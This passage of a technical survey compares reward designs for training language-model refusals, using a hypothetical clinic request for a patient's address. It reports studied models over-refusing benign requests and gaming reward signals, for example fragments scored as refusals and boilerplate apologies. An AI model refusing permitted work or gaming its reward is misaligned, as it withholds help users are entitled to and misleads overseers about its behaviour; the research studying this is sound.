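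Averages can hide the remaining errors. If polarity decided the ranking for 2 prompts in every 100, a scorer that got both wrong could still rank the other 98 well, and its benchmark score would barely change. Safety training concentrates on prompts where polarity decides the ranking. The successful runs are therefore good evidence that reference-based rewards can teach translation, explanation and general helpfulness, but little evidence that they can teach refusals.

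### Runs in which similarity rewards failed

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, tested BERTScore on a task where content is easier to check. The task is to reconstruct a short text from the numbers another language model produces internally while processing it. To improve the reconstructions, they trained their model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another. They sampled eight reconstructions of each text and, after some filtering, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring.

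A language model then answered questions about the original text using only the reconstruction, and a judge graded the answers from 0 to 1. "Gist" questions covered the main point, and "detail" questions covered a specific fact.

| Score used to choose the pairs | BERTScore | Gist | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 0.424 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| BERTScore | 0.423 | 0.247 | 0.332 |
| Judged gist | 0.348 | 0.363 | 0.422 |
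| Judged detail | 0.364 | 0.324 | 0.405 |

Training on pairs chosen by BERTScore did not improve the content, but training on pairs chosen by the language model judge improved it considerably while BERTScore fell. The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. The improvement may be somewhat inflated, because the same model chose the pairs and graded the final results.

Training on BERTScore didn't raise BERTScore either, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model does maximize the score. Zhao and colleagues accepted pairs with any positive difference in BERTScore but required a gap of more than 0.2 for the judged rewards, so BERTScore might have done better with clearer pairs.

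In the clinic example, choosing only the extremes would make DPO pair the refusal in the reference's wording with the safe redirection and leave out the harmful answer. But if the model hadn't written that refusal, training would favour the harmful answer over the safe redirection.

In an older study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) rewarded game-playing agents for the cosine similarity between what had just happened on screen and a written instruction, such as "climb down the right ladder". The scorers used CLIP, a vision-language model whose trouble with negation later studies have examined in detail. When the researchers changed an instruction to "do not do" the same thing, its similarity to the original behaviour stayed high.

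Across three games, agents with the two cosine rewards scored 41% and 49% lower than agents rewarded for exploring. They also did worse than agents with no extra reward. In one game, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The agents' instructions were not negated, so these results concern false positives of every kind and don't isolate the effect of negation.

Repairing a scorer before training may not be enough. Huang and colleagues trained their scorers with altered pairs as negative examples, but false positives persisted. On held-out data from the game Crafter, about 98% of the matches the scorers accepted were correct, yet agents trained with them still did badly. A model in training produces behaviour that the test data doesn't contain, including behaviour that exploits the scorer's errors. A similarity scorer that passes a test on stored refusals could fail in the same way once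 a model is trained to maximise its score.

In simulations, rewarding the wrong behaviour hurt agents more than failing to reward the right behaviour. Huang and colleagues therefore replaced the continuous cosine with a single reward of 1, given only when similarity passed a high threshold. This raised scores by 151% and 53% in one game, by 14% and 3% in another, and made almost no difference in the third.

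The remedy would not transfer directly to the clinic, because with a threshold of 0.90, the refusal in the reference's wording and the harmful answer would both earn a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. The size of the damage may also differ, because a game agent can collect small mistaken rewards at every step, while a chatbot's response usually gets one reward at the end.

### Refusal training without a similarity score

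No published run appears to train refusals with only raw similarity to a stored refusal as the reward. Such a run may exist in unpublished or hard-to-find work, but published refusal runs generally use other reward sources. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), for example, uses a guard model.

GRPO can reinforce harmful answers even without a similarity score. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) points out that when every response to a harmful prompt is unsafe and gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. If the rewards differ, unsafe responses that score above the others can still get a positive advantage, and the group has no safe response for the model to learn from.

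The paper's solution uses a stored safe response but doesn't measure similarity to it. Alongside GRPO, training directly raises the probability of each token in the stored response, given the tokens before it. In the clinic's refusal, this makes "cannot" more likely after "I" and "can" less likely. It therefore directly trains the model on the one word whose effect a similarity score dilutes.

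## Training runs that reward refusals by other means

In published refusal training, developers usually check for refusals with a phrase list, a trained classifier or a grader, which is a language model that reads the request and the response together. They rarely score a response by its similarity to a stored refusal. Their checks avoid the similarity score's problem of giving too little weight to a "not", but they make other mistakes. Two of the published rewards also include a word-overlap score, and in one of them that score could outweigh the refusal check.

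### Phrase lists in RULE and AlphaAlign

In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to refuse questions about one person, such as the writer Stephen King, and to keep answering questions about other people. They first fine-tuned the model on example refusals. They then used reinforcement learning on questions about King and closely matched questions about someone else, such as J.K. Rowling. Each response could earn up to one point.

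| Question about | Half a point for | Half a point for |
|---|---|---|
| King | Matching a refusal pattern | Naming King |
| Someone else | Matching no refusal pattern | Enough word overlap with the original model's answer |

The patterns cover phrases such as "I don't know" and "can't provide", and agreed with human labels on more than 95% of sampled training responses. Word overlap counts only when the reference is an answer. The response "I don't know the title of J.K. Rowling's first novel" might get the half point for overlap, but it would not get the other half because it matches a refusal pattern.

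The table shows how much the trained models' answers overlapped with the correct ones. A low score on questions the model should refuse means it withheld the information.

| Version | Questions to refuse | Questions to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Example refusals only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Full method with GRPO | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| Full method without example refusals | 71.4 | 85.2 |
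| Full method without matched questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

The full method worked, but the model scored 14 points lower on questions it should have answered. Without the matched questions, the model refused almost everything. Without the example refusals, it hardly changed, because it seldom wrote a refusal that the reward could reinforce. The training data therefore mattered at least as much as the phrase list.

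The list has gaps. One pattern is "Unfortunately" followed by a comma. If the clinic adopted this reward, "Unfortunately, Anna Weber lives at 14 Mill Lane" would earn the full point, because it matches a pattern and names the patient, while "Sorry, but medical records are confidential" would earn nothing. The low scores on questions about King suggest that the trained model seldom exploited such gaps.

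*AlphaAlign* makes refusals easier to recognize by telling the model how to word them. Its prompt asks the model to reason about safety and then answer unsafe requests with a phrase like "Sorry, I can't comply". Matching a refusal pattern raises the reward on harmful requests and lowers it on benign ones. An answer to a benign request can also earn a helpfulness bonus if it is better than the group's average. The bonus is never negative, so it can't make a mediocre answer score below a refusal. The paper reports more refusals of harmful requests and less over-refusal. Standard wording helps the patterns catch genuine refusals, but a response can still add harmful content after the expected phrase.

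### Over-refusal in models that answer questions about images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied reward hacking, which means earning more reward without doing the task better. They trained models to answer questions about images, and their simplest reward used a list of eleven refusal phrases to assign these points:

| Request | Refusing | Answering |
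|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

These points favour refusal even if the phrase list has no errors. Suppose the only information available about a request is the probability p that it is risky rather than benign. Refusing scores 3p − 1.5(1 − p) on average, and answering scores the negative of that, so refusing scores higher whenever p is above one third. The reward also subtracts 0.01 points per word, so a 10-word refusal scores higher than a 100-word answer once p exceeds about 23%.

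A larger model judged the responses. With ambiguous requests excluded, it labelled 42.6% of those from the smallest model (2 billion parameters) as reward hacking, and 18.3% of those from a model with 32 billion parameters. The smallest model's figure was 48.1% when ambiguous requests were included. The label covers unnecessary refusals, stock refusals and generic answers, so these figures do not measure over-refusal alone.

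Yao and colleagues then added a score for word overlap with a reference answer. For risky requests, the reference was a short refusal, which makes this reward the closest published relative of the one in the clinic example. If c is the fraction of the reference's distinct words that appear in the response, and b is the score for refusing or answering, the reward is

R = 0.5b + 3√c

plus small adjustments for length and repetition. For risky requests, b is now +2 for refusing and −2.5 for answering. The table applies this formula to the clinic, with "I cannot give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber" as the reference. It assumes that the phrase list classifies every response correctly.

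| Response | Refusal check | Word overlap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference refusal | +1 | 3 | 4 |
| "I can give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber: 14 Mill Lane." | −1.25 | 2.86 | 1.61 |
| "Sorry, but medical records are confidential." | +1 | 0 | 1 |

The harmful answer outscores the confidentiality notice even though the refusal check classifies both correctly. The check separates them by only 2.25 points, while word overlap can be worth up to 3. A refusal detector added to a similarity reward therefore needs a large enough weight to override the similarity score.

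Adding the overlap score reduced reward hacking from 42.6% to 25.5% for the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% for the largest. But three quarters of the test requests were benign, and the judge's criteria for hacking focused on unhelpful and overcautious responses. The stored refusals may also have been too generic for a model to copy in a harmful answer. The experiment is good evidence that a reference can reduce over-refusal, but it doesn't show how often the reward favoured a harmful answer.

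Yao and colleagues also tested an extreme reward that didn't depend on the request. It gave 5 points for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request", 1 point for any other response containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further penalty for length. After training with GRPO, the judge found reward hacking in 48–53% of responses. The figure was 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others but doesn't divide by their spread. Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation weakens extreme rewards. The step that amplifies tiny differences in cosine may therefore also limit the damage from a very large mistaken reward.

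### A refusal classifier in four unlearning rewards

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* compares rewards for making a model withhold information about a famous person. The goal, unlike in *RULE*, is a useful answer about the broader topic, such as martial arts in general when someone asks about Bruce Lee.

Let F be 1 if a response contains none of the forbidden terms and 0 otherwise. Let p be the probability, according to a trained refusal classifier, that the response is a refusal. Three of the rewards are

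Word-matching: F

Anti-refusal: 0.4F + 0.6(1 − p)F

Pro-refusal: p

The fourth uses a grader with a rubric. The grader gives 0 if the model refuses or reveals information about the person, 1 if it gives useful information about the broader topic, and values in between for partial successes.

A different language model then checked the trained models' responses to new questions. The table gives median results over ten famous people for models with 7 billion parameters. The researchers had first fine-tuned these models on examples of broad answers.

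| Reward | Useful on the broader topic | Reveals information about the person | Refuses or avoids the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-matching | 96% | 50% | 18% |
| Anti-refusal | 98% | 37% | 46% |
| Rubric | 98% | 2% | 78% |
| Pro-refusal | 9% | 7% | 95% |

The categories overlap. A general essay on martial arts counts as useful and also as avoiding the question about Bruce Lee, so the rubric's 78% doesn't mean that the model usually refused.

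With the word-matching reward, the 7-billion-parameter model often revealed information in words that weren't on the forbidden list, whereas the smallest model refused or avoided the question 98% of the time. The reward also gives 0 to "I can't discuss Karl Marx" because the refusal names him, and a reward based on similarity to a forbidden answer would have the same fault. *RULE* gives half a point for naming the person.

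The pro-refusal reward worked as intended but probably increased over-refusal. The runs used only questions about the person, so refusing was never penalized. In the 3-billion-parameter models, the benchmark score for questions on related subjects fell by 0.129 with this reward, compared with 0.057 to 0.100 with the other three.

Some models also learned to exploit the classifier. One model, trained to earn the pro-refusal reward, answered a question about Marlon Brando's acting with "This method is transformative", which the classifier counted as a refusal. Another, trained to avoid refusals, answered a question about Karl Marx with an apology and several sentences about its guidelines, and the classifier counted this as a non-refusal. The classifier did not confuse "can" with "cannot" in either case.

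### Why a trained boundary can find what cosine misses

A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. It can therefore use a signal that has little effect on cosine similarity, as the classifiers trained to detect "not" did.

In the invented example below, each embedding has two numbers. The large one reflects a response's wording, and the small one is positive if the response withholds the address. The classifier has learned a weight of 0 for wording and 1 for withholding.

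| Response | Embedding | Cosine with the reference | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference refusal | (10, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in similar wording | (10, −1) | 0.98 | −1 |
| Refusal in other words | (2, 1) | 0.93 | 1 |

Cosine similarity ranks the harmful answer above the reworded refusal, but the classifier separates the harmful answer from both refusals. Like re-weighted cosines, the classifier works only if the embeddings already encode the difference between refusals and harmful answers.

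Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, built a reward from such classifiers. They put one on each layer of the model they were training and combined the results. Each classifier used the embedding of the response's last token, which can reflect both the request and the whole response. A sentence encoder that embeds only the response leaves out the request.

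Deng and colleagues also tried averaging the embeddings of all the tokens. They tested this version and the last-token version by sampling several responses from Llama-2-7B and keeping the one with the highest reward. On Salad-Bench, the last-token version lowered the rate of harmful responses, measured with a guard model, from 35.2% to 17.7%, while the averaged version raised it to 43.4%. Deng and colleagues suspect that averaging mixes in too much irrelevant information, much as shared words outweigh a "not" in cosine similarity. On another benchmark, the two versions did about equally well.

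For training, they used the reward to choose pairs of responses for DPO and to set how strongly the model should prefer one to the other. If the responses score s₁ and s₂, the target probability of preferring the first is

c = exp(αs₁) / (exp(αs₁) + exp(αs₂))

With α = 1, scores of 2 and 0 give a target of 0.88. Equal scores give 0.5, so the model learns no preference between the two responses.

On average, this lowered Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful responses from 41.1% to 21.4%, compared with 25.7% for ordinary DPO. A much more resource-intensive method with a separate reward model reached 17.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the advantage over ordinary DPO was only about one percentage point. There were also signs of reduced helpfulness. Selecting responses by the reward led to more partial refusals on XSTest, and training lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 45.9%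 to 43.5%.

Training also changes the embeddings the classifiers depend on, so Deng and colleagues updated the classifiers after every batch. A classifier trained on safe and unsafe responses could learn to rely on refusal phrases, as some guard models do.

### Separate questions for refusing and complying

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, divided the grading into yes-or-no questions. One asks whether a response states that it can't comply, and another asks whether it provides any part of what the user requested. Others cover apologies, judgmental language and similar details. A grader estimates the probability φᵢ that the answer to each question is yes, and the total reward is

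R = H + Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ

Here H is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and wᵢ is the weight of question i. Mu and colleagues fit the weights using sets of responses ranked according to written rules. They minimized max(0, 1 + R_worse − R_better), which is zero only when R is at least one point higher for the better response.

Asking separately whether a response refuses and whether it complies can catch a disclosure that opens with an apology, as can the pair of affirmative statements suggested for NLI models. Under the rules, a response that provides harmful content ranks lowest whether or not it apologizes. The confidentiality notice might rank below an explicit refusal because it never clearly states an inability to comply, but it should still rank above the disclosure.

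Human evaluators compared the trained models:

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Benign requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with rule-based rewards produced a slightly less safe model than training on human ratings, but one that refused far fewer benign requests. The first model trained on the human ratings had refused every benign request in the test while scoring perfectly on safety. Its reward data contained too few examples in which a refusal of a benign request ranked low.

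The grader's quality mattered too. On a set of labelled responses, the smallest grader answered 43.8% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and the largest 93.6%. Models trained with smaller graders were about as safe but refused more benign requests. Current models are much stronger than the 2024 graders, but a safety test alone could still miss this over-refusal.

### Multiplying safety by helpfulness

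OpenAI later used a different reward for GPT-5. In the method that Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe, one reward model scores how well a response follows the safety policy and another scores its helpfulness. With both scores between 0 and 1, the reward is

r = h × s

A response can get a high helpfulness score h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a good alternative. The safety score s is 0 for a severe violation of the policy and 1 for full compliance. The scores in this table are invented.

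| Response to the request for Anna Weber's address | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| "I can't share her address, but the records office can forward a letter to her." | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |
| "I'm sorry, I really shouldn't share this, but it is 14 Mill Lane." | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't give the full address, but she lives near the mill." | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

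The safe redirection scores highest, and the disclosure gets no credit for its apology. The reward doesn't compare responses with a stored refusal, so negation blindness in a similarity scorer can't affect it. But the bare refusal scores lower than the response that reveals part of the address. A modest grading error could also put the apologetic disclosure above the bare refusal. If the safety model gave the disclosure 0.3 instead of 0, its reward would be 0.27.

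Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

Automated grading of responses to about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts gave a similar result. The new method improved safety on requests with unclear intent. Safety stayed roughly the same on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, though it was slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than one point out of four, but a bare refusal gets the lowest score on this scale, so any useful redirection raises the average.

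The evidence on over-refusal is encouraging but less direct, because helpfulness scores depend on the quality of the answers as well as on how often the model refuses. Helpfulness on benign requests rose slightly. On 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous, it rose by about half a point with no loss of safety.

GPT-5 Thinking also did better than the refusal-trained o3. Among its unsafe responses to the biology prompts, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence of the reward's effect than the one between matched models.

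### Different rewards for the reasoning and the answer

A model that reasons before answering may refuse as soon as it finds a harmful interpretation of a request. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) tried to reduce these refusals by rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter model for exploring harmful interpretations before giving a safe answer.

On harmful requests, a moderation model rates the reasoning and the final answer separately for harm, from 0 to 1. The reward for the answer is 1 minus its harm score, while the reward for the reasoning is its harm score, capped at 0.3. On harmless requests, the reward is the average of two helpfulness scores, one from a reward model and one from a language-model judge.

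At first, Kim and Kumar added the two safety rewards together and applied the sum to the whole output. The reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. Training was stable when each reward applied only to its own part of the output.

To measure the result, they combined the share of attacks the model resisted, a, with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered, b:

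Score = √((a² + b²)/2)

The model scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for one trained only on helpfulness and the safety of its answers. The score combines safety with answering harmless requests, and its formula slightly favours an imbalance between the two. A model with 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for answering harmless requests gets 0.906, while one with 0.9 for both gets 0.9, so a higher combined score doesn't prove that over-refusal fell.

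Kim and Kumar also started the model's reasoning with harmful text from another model. On two sets of harmful requests, its answers then had average safety scores of 0.901 and 0.815, compared with 0.869 and 0.769 for the model trained without the reasoning reward.

A moderation model that scores only the answer could give a high safety score to a reply that discloses where one of the clinic's patients lives. The sentence "She lives at 14 Mill Lane" contains nothing obviously harmful unless one knows that someone asked for a patient's private address.

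### How the errors compare

The next table shows how three kinds of reward would probably treat responses to the request for Anna Weber's address. The similarity score uses the stored refusal that restates the request, and the phrase list contains "I'm sorry" and "I cannot".

| Response | Similarity | Phrase list | Grader asked whether the response gives the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, but medical records are confidential." | Too low | Too low | Correct |
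| "I can give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber: 14 Mill Lane." | Too high | Correct | Correct |
| "I'm sorry, I really shouldn't share this, but it is 14 Mill Lane." | Correctly low | Too high | Correct, unless the apology misleads it |

Similarity and phrase matching miss different harmful answers. Requiring a response to pass both checks would catch both disclosures, but it would also reject the confidentiality notice. A grader can avoid this trade-off by checking what the response provides, as long as its instructions don't depend on a single "not".

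Training can exploit a grader's errors, just as it can exploit a similarity scorer's. Suppose a classifier gives seven genuine refusals 0.90 each and a meaningless fragment 0.95. GRPO would give the fragment an advantage of +2.65 and discourage all seven refusals. If the scores were rounded to 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, all eight responses would tie. The fragment would still score higher than any response rounded to 0, so rounding limits this kind of exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

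Developers can detect the problem by checking the trained model with a grader that was not used in its reward. In the unlearning study, the refusal classifier classified the boilerplate about Karl Marx as a non-refusal, but the separate language model labeled it as avoidance.
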